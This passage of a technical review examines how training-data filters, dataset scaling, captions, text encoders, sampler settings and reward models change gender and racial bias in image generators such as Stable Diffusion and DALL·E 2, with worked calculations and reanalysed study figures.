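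Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 4,614 images from captions of real photographs, then ran them through the model's safety checker, which flags unsafe output. Women appeared in 35% of the original photographs but accounted for 52% of the flagged images. However, the checker flagged only 36 images, and the 52% seems to mean 16 of the 31 with a clear gender. If women's true share of flagged images were 35%, a result that high would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. Garcia and colleagues could not tell whether the model drew women in a more sexualised way or the checker was quicker to flag them.

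To see how much OpenAI's filter changed the overall balance, suppose a collection has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and that pictures disappear at the same rate as the words.

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 500 | 50.0% |
| After filtering | 430 | 470 | 47.8% |
| Weight per remaining picture | 1/0.86 = 1.163 | 1/0.94 = 1.064 | |
| After weighting | 500 | 500 | 50.0% |

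A change of 2.2 percentage points is far too small to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives. Suppose women had made up 30% of them before filtering and 5% afterwards. If the model matched the proportions in its data, the filter would have had to remove 88% of the pictures of female chief executives, even if it removed none of the men. More likely, the filter removed a larger share of women from business pictures than from the collection as a whole, and the model then exaggerated the difference, as classifier-free guidance can do. A word count across the whole dataset can therefore hide a large change in one occupation.

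### Reweighting

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers from both. OpenAI could have chosen groups by hand and weighted each one, as in the table, but it wanted a method that would also find changes nobody had thought to look for.

The classifier's guess gives the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

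If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which means images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. During training, the program multiplies the model's error on the image by 4, which has the same effect as including the image four times.

This works because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from each dataset, so the ratio estimates how much more common a kind of image was before filtering. Multiplying its frequency in the filtered data by that ratio gives back the original frequency. In the example above, pictures of women would get a weight of 50/47.8, or 1.047, and pictures of men 50/52.2, or 0.957. Both weights are nine-tenths of those in the table, so they restore the same balance.

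The method works only if the classifier is imperfect. Every image in the filtered dataset is also in the unfiltered one, so a classifier that learned exactly which images the filter rejects would give all the remaining images the same weight and leave the bias uncorrected. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it would recognise broad kinds of picture without reproducing the filter's individual decisions.

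OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. On the prompts where it had found bias, the model's output became much more like that of the unfiltered model. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values, one slightly below and one slightly above. (OpenAI lists the two words in a different order from the figures, so it is unclear which is which.)

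Reweighting undoes the filter's effect but not the original bias. The unfiltered model already drew more male than female chief executives, and a perfectly corrected model would do the same. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely, because it only gives more weight to the pictures of women that passed. DALL·E 2 remained heavily skewed, and Luccioni and colleagues found it more skewed than Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.

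### The filters in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stable Diffusion 1.4 often sexualised people of certain nationalities. The filter for version 2.0 made this much less common, a benefit that the gender results alone don't show.

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) generated 100 images with version 1.4 for each of 50 countries, using prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body", and checked them with software that detects exposed genitals. On average, about 35% of the images were explicit, but for Japan the share was over 75%. The training data had a similar pattern. Among the 100 images in LAION-2B-en that best matched each phrase, 90% were explicit for Japan, compared with an average of 22%.

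They also ran both versions on 4,703 prompts from real users that were likely to produce offensive images, with ten images per prompt.

| Share of images classified as inappropriate | 1.4 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality prompts (nudity only) | 36% | 12% |
| Users' prompts: sexual content | 35% | 29% |
| Users' prompts: hate | 40% | 44% |
| Users' prompts: harassment | 34% | 40% |
| Users' prompts: violence | 43% | 44% |
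| Users' prompts: illegal activity | 34% | 37% |
| Users' prompts: all seven categories | 39% | 40% |

Nudity for the nationality prompts fell by two thirds. Sexual content fell less for the users' prompts, and the total across all categories did not fall because several others rose slightly. The classifier for those other categories often flags harmless pictures, so the small increases may not mean much. The filter targeted only sexual content, and there is no sign that it made the model safer in other ways.

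The filter's effect on the bias is less certain than its effect on nudity. Schramowski and colleagues give only an average for version 2.0, so the gap between Japan and other countries could have persisted at a lower level. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, which might encode fewer sexual associations for some nationalities. The change therefore appears in a trained model, but attributing it to the filter is an inference, though a very plausible one for nudity.

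Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such images from training data. Their method steers the picture away from a written description of unwanted content during generation, which works only if the model has learned what that content looks like. With version 1.4, the method reduced nudity for the nationality prompts to 9%, a lower rate than filtering achieved. With version 2.0, the method and filtering together reduced it to 6%.

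The filter for version 2.0 may also have removed more women than men, as OpenAI's did. Women's share of the captions that Luccioni and colleagues counted fell from 38.0% in version 1.4 to 33.5% in version 2, which is consistent with this. If a filter changed the ratio of women to men as much as OpenAI's did, and the change carried over directly to the model's output, the share would fall from 38.0% to 35.9%, about half of the observed fall. This is only an estimate of what a similar filter would do, and the new text encoder could account for the whole fall.

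Comparing version 2.1 with 2.0 is a better test, because the developers loosened the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 late in 2.1's training. The 0.1 cut-off removed every picture with an estimated 10% or greater chance of being unsafe. If those estimates were accurate, about nine in ten pictures just above that cut-off were harmless. The 0.98 cut-off restored almost all of the harmless pictures, along with many sexual ones. If the stricter filter removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, version 2.1 should show more women than 2.0 for the same prompts.

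Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 share a text encoder and a network design, so comparing them would come closer to OpenAI's experiment than comparing any other pair of Stable Diffusion releases. None of the version comparisons described so far tested both. Gupta and Brown found almost the same share of men in 2.1 as in 1.5, so there is no clear sign of a lasting drop in the share of women. Without results for 2.0, though, we can't tell whether the share fell in that version and recovered in 2.1.

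### Evidence from text filters

Developers of language models also filter their training data, and researchers have measured which people the removed text mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages that mention people with a Wikipedia entry. Five detect harmful language, and two detect text that resembles a high-quality source.

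The filters for harmful language removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The largest difference came from a list of obscene words, which removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harmful-language filters removed was pornographic actor, which supports OpenAI's first explanation. Such a filter can therefore reduce women's presence in the data even when it works as intended.

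The quality filters had the opposite effect and removed far more text. One favoured pages similar to those that Reddit users had linked to, and it removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't count this as a side effect of removing harm, because the quality filters left most of the harmful sentences in place. But a model learns from the text that remains, regardless of why the rest was removed. From their figures, women's share of all mentions would fall from 21.5% to 21.2% with the list of obscene words and rise to 24.7% with the Reddit-based filter.

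Developers of image models also use quality filters, such as the aesthetic scores for Stable Diffusion 1 and 3. Either filter could have changed the balance of women and men more than the filter for sexual content did. The text results can't be used to predict the direction of the change, because people like pages and pictures for largely different reasons.

### Does a larger dataset contain more hate?

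Adding more images does not change a dataset's demographic shares if the new images resemble the old ones. For a group that makes up p₁ of the first n₁ images and p₂ of the n₂ new ones, its new share is

p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

If women appear in half of 400 million training images, adding 1.6 billion images in which women appear 40% of the time lowers their overall share to 42%.

The best-known test, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), compares LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images and captions, with the later LAION-2B-en, which has about 2 billion and supplied the training images for Stable Diffusion 1. The study sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one. A program that detects racist and misogynistic language estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, that it was aggressive,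 and that it was aimed at a particular group. Captions counted if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

The share of such captions rose by 15%, from 0.298% in the smaller collection to 0.344% in the larger one. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of "nearly 12%" because it compares the top of the likely range for the smaller collection (0.304%) with the bottom of the range for the larger one (0.341%).

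The samples are so large that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the collections differ in more than size. Their creators kept an image only if its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, was high enough, and they lowered the minimum from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues mention this, and also suspect that the larger collection drew on lower-quality parts of the web. They used one hate detector and recommend repeating the test with others. They tested only the captions, so the result doesn't directly measure who appears in the pictures.

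Filters that examine only images, such as the one for Stable Diffusion 2, can miss hateful captions. In the part of LAION-2B-en that the image filter rated as safe, about 0.24% of captions were still likely to be hateful, and some of them accompanied inoffensive pictures. A model trained on the filtered data could still learn to connect an ordinary picture of a woman with an abusive description.

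### Faces labelled as criminals

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the larger collection affected trained models by testing CLIP models that other researchers had trained on each collection. CLIP models match images to text and do not generate pictures. The test images were 597 portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, all with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. For each portrait, the model had to choose the best match from eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

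The study covers 14 trained models, but only three designs were trained on both the 400-million-image collection and the 2-billion-image one. These are ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32, with about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L-14, with 428 million. The table gives the share of men whom each model labelled "criminal", first for the smaller collection and then for the larger.

| Men in the portraits | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
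|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.0% → 49.5% | 99.5% → 79.6% | 12.4% → 77.4% |
| Latino | 84.1% → 38.5% | 98.1% → 51.0% | 1.9% → 71.2% |
| White | 62.6% → 26.9% | 89.3% → 33.3% | 8.1% → 61.3% |
| Asian | 41.8% → 9.6% | 88.9% → 9.6% | 0% → 28.9% |

The large model became much more likely to label men as criminals, while both smaller models became less likely to do so. In the large model, the rate rose by 65 percentage points for Black men, to six times its earlier level, and by 69 percentage points for Latino men. The study's summary incorrectly gives these increases as 65% and 69%. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, 2023) had earlier found that the tendency to link Black men with "criminal" rose fivefold, and that the same tendency for Black women doubled. The large model's results fit that finding, but the smaller models' results show that the increase was not a general effect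 of more data.

The difference in how often Black and White men are labeled as criminals is closer to what bias usually means than the overall rate is. A model that labeled everyone a criminal would be useless, but it would treat all groups alike. With more training data, the gap grew from 4 to 16 points in the large model and from 10 to 46 points in ViT-B-32. ViT-B-32 labeled fewer men as criminals overall, but the larger dataset reduced the rate much more for White men than for Black men. The gap shrank only in ViT-B-16, from 26 to 23 points.

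The large model divides a fixed total probability among eight labels, so an increase for one must lower at least one other. For Black men, its average probability for "criminal" rose by 63 points, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" barely changed. The larger dataset mostly replaced one hostile label with another for this group. The probability of "human being" rose by 50 points for Asian men and fell by 56 for White women, the largest drop of any group.

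Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels, a different sentence template or another choice of model could reverse such results. The models also differ in training details such as batch size and number of passes through the data. Judging by the names of the published models, those trained on the larger collection processed about two and a half times as many images, counting repeats. The experiment therefore shows that a new training run on a larger dataset can change which groups a model treats worst, but not how much of the change comes from the number of images.

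The link with crime also predates the larger dataset. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in the smaller dataset. Men, and people who appeared Black or Middle Eastern, were disproportionately linked with crime-related content.

Other comparisons of CLIP models also found more bias with more data. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) found more bias in OpenCLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs than in those trained on 400 million. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 CLIP models for the snap judgements that people make from faces, such as whether someone looks trustworthy. Models trained on the largest dataset reproduced subtler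 judgements than the others, and their pattern of judgements was more like that of humans. A larger dataset can therefore teach a model associations that are too rare or faint to learn from a smaller one, even if the mix of images stays the same.

These findings are relevant to Stable Diffusion because its text encoders are CLIP models. Wolfe and colleagues found the same kind of facial judgement in Stable Diffusion models with a CLIP text encoder, and this judgement overlapped with racial bias in XL-Turbo, a faster variant of XL. But they did not train one image generator on the smaller dataset and another on the larger, then compare the people in their images. The effect of enlarging the data for image generators is still only inferred from captions and from models that label faces.

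### Replacing one source with another

A developer can also replace one training collection with another of similar size. Comparing CLIP with OpenCLIP gives a rough test of the effect because both were trained by the same method, CLIP on 400 million private image-text pairs and the matching OpenCLIP models on LAION-400M. The published version of *Data Matters Most*, by Al Sahili and colleagues, concludes that the source of the data is the key determinant of bias. The data source also determined which corrective methods worked best, so a method that suits one version may do less for its successor. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about training data after analyzing 131 CLIP models and 26 datasets.

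Researchers can easily misjudge which of two sources is more skewed. Garcia and colleagues compared Google's Conceptual Captions, which software collected from the web, with MSCOCO, a smaller dataset annotated by hand. They concluded that the web data were less balanced, because the gap between men and women was 28.5 percentage points in Conceptual Captions and 23.7 in MSCOCO.

However, more than a quarter of the people in MSCOCO have no gender label, which lowers the shares of both women and men and narrows the gap between them. Among people with a label, women make up 33.3% in MSCOCO and 35.6% in Conceptual Captions. The same correction changes the result for skin tone, with darker-skinned people making up 11.7% of those with a label in MSCOCO and 16.5% in Conceptual Captions. The web data are therefore slightly more balanced on both gender and skin tone. A developer who relied on the original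 gaps would have expected switching to web data to make a model more biased.

Stable Diffusion's largest replacement of training data was the move to a private dataset for XL. Because that dataset is private, Wu and colleagues' guess that pictures of Asian people were added remains speculation.

### Generated images as training data

Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 were trained partly on synthetic images. Later developers may also collect generated images from the web by accident. If those images exaggerate a stereotype, they could make the next model's training data more skewed and lead that model to exaggerate the stereotype further.

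An invented example shows when this would happen. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a dataset are women, and that a generator trained on it draws women 84% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for classifier-free guidance. Replacing 30% of the real pictures with generated ones raises women's share of the data to

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 84% = 74%

If the developer trains a new generator on this mixture and repeats the process, always keeping the same 70% of real pictures, the share levels off at about 76% because the real pictures limit the feedback. If each round instead replaces 30% of the current dataset, real and generated pictures alike, the real ones gradually disappear and the share approaches 100%.

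Generated images can also reduce a skew. If the developer asks for equal numbers of female and male nurses, the same replacement lowers women's share from 70% to 64%. The effect depends on whether the generated images are more or less skewed than those they replace.

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen and colleagues mixed generated images into training sets and measured the bias of the models trained on them. Bias did not rise uniformly, and on some tasks it fell. But these models interpret or describe images, and an image generator could be affected differently because it learns to reproduce its training images. The study also tested only one round of replacement, so it can't show whether bias builds up over several generations of models.

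The model card for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium does not specify what share of the model's billion training images was synthetic, which generator produced the synthetic images or which people they show. These images could have caused the model's lower share of men or its tendency to show software engineers as Asian, but no published measurement links them to either result.

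## Can a shift between releases be traced to the new data?

Researchers have not yet traced a shift in bias between Stable Diffusion releases to new training data. They have shown that the earliest versions follow the gender balance of their public training images fairly closely. But captions, text encoders, sampling settings and preference scores can also change who appears in the pictures, and the training data for the later versions are private.

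### Two releases, many changes

Suppose Asian people make up 20% of the faces an old version generates for some prompt and 70% of those from its successor, and that the developers changed both the training data and the text encoder. To find out which change mattered, someone would have to train the two missing models in this table. (The figures are invented.)

| | Old text encoder | New text encoder |
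|---|---|---|
| Old data | 20% (old release) | ? |
| New data | ? | 70% (new release) |

If the model with the new data and the old encoder gives 70%, and the one with the old data and the new encoder gives 20%, the data explain the shift. If the results are reversed, the encoder explains it. If both models stay near 20%, the shift requires both changes together. Generating more pictures from the two releases cannot supply the results for these two missing models.

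Real updates often change more than two things. Developers may replace the images, the captions, the text encoder, the network, the sampler (the procedure that removes noise step by step) and the final tuning. If each of these six components has an old and a new version, there are 64 possible combinations, and the two releases cover only two of them. OpenAI's test of its filter was informative because only the data differed.

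Some newer systems also use a language model that follows built-in instructions to add details such as colour, quantity and composition to the user's prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) describes the effect of this step on fairness as underexplored.

### How closely do the pictures follow the data?

New data can cause a shift only if a model's output depends on its training images. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. For each of several thousand words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the matching captions in LAION-400M and calculated women's share of the images that showed only women or only men. They generated 100 pictures per word with each version and compared the shares.

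The two sets of shares correlated at 0.80 for both versions. A straight line fitted to the data accounted for 64% of the variation between words in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. The true link may be stronger, because the two versions were trained on subsets of a later, larger collection, for which LAION-400M is only a stand-in.

A good fit doesn't mean that the shares in the training data and the output are equal, though, because a model that doubled every word's distance from an even split would also fit a straight line. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the captions came with pictures of non-White people. So even where the training data are public, the link between data and output is much better established for gender than for race.

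### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its training data?

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar compared versions 1.4 and 1.5 with the public dataset they were trained on. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. For comparison, they drew 500 training images per occupation from those with captions that mention the occupation.

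CLIP labelled the gender in both sets. The team kept only images with a single face and a gender probability of at least 90%, then calculated amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the output is more skewed than the data. In their example, women make up 25% of the training images for "engineer" and 10% of the generated ones, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

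Version 1.4 seemed to amplify gender bias by an average of 12.57 points, but much of that came from the way people write captions. On average, 59.5% of captions included the person's gender, and this was more common when the gender was unexpected for the job. Captions included gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

A picture captioned simply "mechanic" is therefore more likely to show a man than mechanic pictures in general, and the prompt "a mechanic" resembles those plain captions. In the engineer example, 40% of the images whose captions state a gender show women, compared with 10% of the rest. The model also shows women in 10% of its images, so it does not amplify the bias in the images whose captions resemble the prompt.

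Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts. In one version, they removed captions that state a gender. In another, they used software to pick the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, which also dealt with ambiguous words. For instance, captions with "president" often refer to the head of a company or association, while the model generated images of national leaders.

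| Training captions compared with the prompts | Amplification, 1.4 | Amplification, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Those that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those closest in meaning to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest in meaning, with no gender stated | 4.35 | 3.59 |

A final test used the training captions as prompts. Amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points, and to 2.05 points for captions that state no gender. Stable Diffusion therefore adds little gender bias when prompts match its training captions.

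Part of the amplification remains unexplained. In version 1.4, it was still 8.72 points for "a portrait photo", a common wording in bias tests, even with the closest captions that state no gender. Seshadri and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the CLIP text encoder, because OpenAI has not published its training data. And they left out occupations where the majority gender differed between the training images and the output. A stereotype reverses in those cases, so the study explains the amount of bias better than it explains shifts.

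Versions 1.4 and 1.5 share their final training subset, so comparing their two columns holds the data nearly constant, which is rarely possible. Their averages differ by less than one point.

### New captions for the same pictures

These results help to show how rewriting half of the captions for version 3 could have affected the people it draws.

Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of engineers, with the shares from the example above. Half the captions state a gender, and 200 of those 500 pictures show women. The other half state no gender, and 50 of those 500 pictures show women. A developer then rewrites a random half of all the captions.

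| What the new captions mention | Captions with "engineer" and no gender | Women's share of those pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 500 | 10% |
| The occupation but not the gender | 750 | 20% |
| Both | 250 | 10% |
| The gender but not the occupation | 250 | 10% |

If the model's output follows the captions that state no gender, the first kind of rewriting doubles the share of women among the engineers it generates. The other two leave the share at 10% and halve the number of examples behind it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts might reduce amplification, but in the table this seems to depend on what the new captions leave out. Software can usually detect a person's apparent gender more easily than their occupation, so the last row may be the most realistic. The captions for version 3 are private, so outsiders cannot check this.

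### Sampler settings

Sampler settings can change the share of men and women without any retraining. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2026), Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of sampling steps from 6 to 250. A visual question-answering model labelled the gender in each image. The share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%.

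The samples ranged from 7,127 usable images at 10 steps to 673 at 250, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 3.8-point change is about as large as the rise in men's share that Gupta and Brown found between versions 2.1 and XL across 20 occupations. Lawyers are only one occupation, and an already skewed one, so the effect could be larger or smaller in others.

Roos and colleagues tested other settings on small models they had trained. One was trained on face photographs in which most young people were women and most old people were men. Its output was less biased than the training data under weak classifier-free guidance and more biased under strong guidance. In a model trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, adding random noise during sampling also increased bias, but only in the middle of the process. The researchers suggest that the biased feature is determined at this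 stage.

One proposed explanation for the effect of the step count is numerical error. With few steps, the sampler makes larger errors early on, which may push a picture away from the most common type and towards a rarer one. On this account, a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model learned. Most users run a few dozen steps, so auditing what a model has learned could require different settings from auditing what people see.

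### Reward models

Reward models score a picture for qualities such as appeal or fit with the prompt. Developers use them to filter training images, tune a network or choose among finished pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising these scores changes the people shown.

The researchers used three models: SDXL-Turbo and SD-Turbo, which are fast variants of XL and version 2.1, and PixArt-α. They first searched for starting noise that made a model draw, for example, an Asian female doctor for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". Then they adjusted the noise in small steps to raise the score, leaving the network unchanged. They labelled race by comparing the generated images with photographs of people who had stated their own race.

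With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the faces that started as non-White ended as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. White faces almost always stayed White. More than 39% of the women became men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

The starting noise was deliberately unusual, so any adjustment might have returned some of these faces to the models' White default. But when the team lowered the scores instead, non-White faces mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the scores favour White faces. In a separate test that supports this, HPS and ImageReward ranked sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in race and gender. They ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest".

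The reward models tended to score men higher in jobs mostly held by men and women higher in jobs mostly held by women. Tuning a network for higher scores could therefore strengthen job stereotypes without adding any pictures of workers. However, Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only the starting noise, so their percentages don't predict what tuning would do. Version 3's developers tuned it on human preferences, and it showed software engineers as Asian more often than before, a shift opposite to the bias in HPS and ImageReward scores.

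### Text encoders

A biased text encoder may skew the output even when the training images are balanced. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, give a mathematical reason. Let d be the distance between the encoder's numbers for "nurse" and for "female nurse". Their proof implies that the total variation distance between the pictures for the two prompts is limited by

TV ≤ L · d · √(T/2)

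where L is the most the network's output can change per unit of change in the encoded text, and T is the length of the noise-removal process. If the encoder places the two prompts close enough together, the network has to draw nearly the same pictures for both, so almost all its nurses will be women. Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the encodings would have to be extremely close for this limit to matter in practice.

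They also trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic images of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. They used word encodings derived from news text instead of a modern text encoder. In these encodings, "nurse" is closer to "woman" (a similarity of 0.44) than to "man" (0.26), and "philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.29) than to "woman" (0.18).

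| Prompt | Women in training images | Women in output | Usable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 50% | 59.6% | 109 |
| Person | 50% | 50.4% | 139 |
| Philosopher | 50% | 44.6% | 130 |

The output leans the same way as the encodings, but the evidence is too weak to support the researchers' claim that it confirms their hypothesis. With samples this small, a balanced model would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time for nurses and 25% for philosophers. They also did not train a second model with neutral encodings, so they did not swap encoders.

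Evidence from Stable Diffusion also suggests that the text encoder contributes to the bias. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found that the encodings of gender-neutral prompts were closer to those of masculine prompts than to those of feminine ones in versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. Replacing CLIP with OpenCLIP for version 2.0 therefore did not remove the male default. *LightFair* (2025) found that the text encoder introduces bias and the image network amplifies it, and that correcting the encoder alone made the images less biased. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) adjusts the text encoder of version 1.5 to change the gender and race of the people in its images.

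None of these studies replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP while keeping everything else fixed. That would require new training, because the two produce encodings of different widths, so a network built for one's encodings cannot use the other's.

### The shift towards Asian faces in XL

Wu and colleagues suggested that new training pictures caused XL to associate some negative traits with Asian people. For "illegal person", the clearest case, this explanation requires all of the following:

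- XL's training data link Asian people with illegality more strongly than the older data did. More pictures of Asian people in general would not be enough, since XL seldom shows them for neutral prompts.
- Many of the relevant captions leave the person's ethnicity unstated. If ethnicity works as gender does in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, captions that state it would have less influence on a prompt that doesn't.
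- The same network and text encoders, trained on the older data, would not produce the shift.
- The shift persists with other wordings and sampler settings.

The older data give little sign of such a link. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching pictures with those in the whole dataset. The share of East Asian people was 22% lower than expected, that of Southeast Asian people was 20% higher, and that of Middle Eastern people was three times the expected level. If data caused the shift, XL's private dataset probably differs from LAION-400M in more than size.

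The earlier update from 1.5 to 2.1 is a reason to doubt that a shift can be traced to new data. Version 1.5 produced mostly Latino faces for "illegal person" and 2.1 produced mostly Black faces, although both were trained on LAION images. The developers had refiltered those images and replaced the text encoder, so the output for this prompt can change a lot without a new source of images.

The shift could come from XL's second text encoder, larger network, use of original image sizes or possible changes to captions. Sampler settings could contribute, although in the lawyer test they changed the shares by only a few points, compared with at least 67 for "illegal person". Reward models like HPS and ImageReward are an unlikely cause because they favour White faces over Asian ones.

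Outsiders can test some of these explanations without the training data. XL's text encoders are public, so researchers could measure whether each one places "an illegal person" closer to "an Asian person" than to "a Latino person". They could also repeat the prompt with different step counts, guidance weights and requested sizes. If the Asian majority disappeared under ordinary settings, the data explanation would be much weaker. If it persisted, the network, the encoders, the captions and the images would all remain possible causes.

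### Retraining on old and new data

The most direct test is to train the same architecture on the old data and on the new data, with the same text encoder, captioning method, training schedule and sampler. Each training run starts from random numbers, so the researchers would need several runs per dataset to see how much the output varies by chance. With k runs on each dataset, the effect of the data and its standard error are

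effect = mean(new) − mean(old)

standard error = √((s²_new + s²_old) / k)

where s is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose three models trained on the old data draw Asian people in 18%, 25% and 32% of pictures, and three trained on the new data do so in 60%, 66% and 72%. The effect is 41 points with a standard error of about 5, so chance differences between runs could not plausibly explain it. Generating 10,000 pictures from a single model would measure that model precisely, but give no information about how a second run would turn out.

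The researchers could also test the text encoder by repeating all six runs with the other encoder, which would fill in the four cells of the earlier table. For XL, only someone with access to the private data could do this at full scale.

Smaller studies have run parts of the experiment. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models on over 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 traits. The models took no prompts and used no guidance, which removes two possible causes of bias. Three runs with different random starts generally converged on the same share for each trait.

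The share of generated images with each trait also stayed close to the share in the training data. The average difference was 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut traits, such as being male, and 3.25 points for traits that are a matter of degree, such as "young". A smaller network trained on the same photographs differed from them more, so the network can change the shares even when the data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues did not compare training on an old and a new dataset, but their results suggest that a large shift in a model of this kind would not be due to the random start alone.

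*Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023) varied the training data and found larger differences between the data and the output. A diffusion model trained on a set of faces that was 57.5% White produced 66% White faces. After training on racially balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 images, the output still leaned strongly towards White faces, most of all with the two largest sets. With gender-balanced sets from another collection, the model produced more women after training on 300 or 10,000 images and more men after training on 1,000.

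Such reversals could come from the dataset's size or from differences between training runs. Perera and Patel repeated the image generation five times but do not describe repeating the training, so their results cannot be used to tell which. They also found that GANs, an older type of image generator, stayed close to an even racial split when trained on the same datasets. But Zhang and colleagues found that a GAN's output differed more from the training data than their large diffusion model's did, so neither type is reliably more faithful to its data.

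An earlier experiment came closer to comparing old and new data, though only with GANs. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained GANs on datasets with different, controlled racial mixes. The output preserved each dataset's mix, so changing the data changed who appeared. But truncation, a setting that improves picture quality by avoiding unusual outputs, worsened the racial imbalance without any change to the training data.

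## Does correcting one bias create another?

Correcting one bias sometimes creates another. Balancing one trait made a second trait less balanced in some tests and more balanced in others. Methods that correct several traits together get the best results. Among commercial systems, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images, and in one test DALL·E 3 replaced the usual male majority with a female one in almost every job.

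### How a correction spreads to other traits

Traits are correlated in training images. If the male nurses in a dataset tend to be older than the female ones, a model that draws more male nurses will also draw more older people. Let m be men's share of the nurses, a the share of older people among the men, and b their share among the women. Then

older people's share = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Suppose 40% of the male nurses a model generates look older, compared with 15% of the female nurses. Raising men's share of the images from 10% to 50% then raises older people's share from 17.5% to 27.5%, even though the age mix within each gender stays the same. This is a second improvement if the model used to show too few older people, but a new bias if it already showed too many.

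Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, measured such effects in Stable Diffusion XL. Their method extends classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes a third prediction, from a text describing the overrepresented group, and the program steers away from it. Leaving out some smoothing, the formula is

D = D₀ + s · [(D_prompt − D₀) − k · (D_bias − D₀)]

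where D₀ is the prediction without a prompt, D_bias is the prediction for the overrepresented group, and s and k set the strength of the two effects.

The team corrected age for chief executives, race for firefighters and gender for nurses. They generated 200 images per occupation with the correction and 200 without it, and two people labelled all 1,200 without knowing which had the correction. The table gives the MAD calculated from their counts. The highest possible MAD is 0.5 for gender, 0.375 for race (four groups) and 0.444 for age (three groups).

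| Occupation and corrected trait | Gender MAD | Race MAD | Age MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, age | 0.495 → 0.465 | 0.345 → 0.139 | 0.214 → 0.361 |
| Firefighter, race | 0.488 → 0.495 | 0.318 → 0.190 | 0.234 → 0.263 |
| Nurse, gender | 0.495 → 0.370 | 0.264 → 0.234 | 0.256 → 0.157 |

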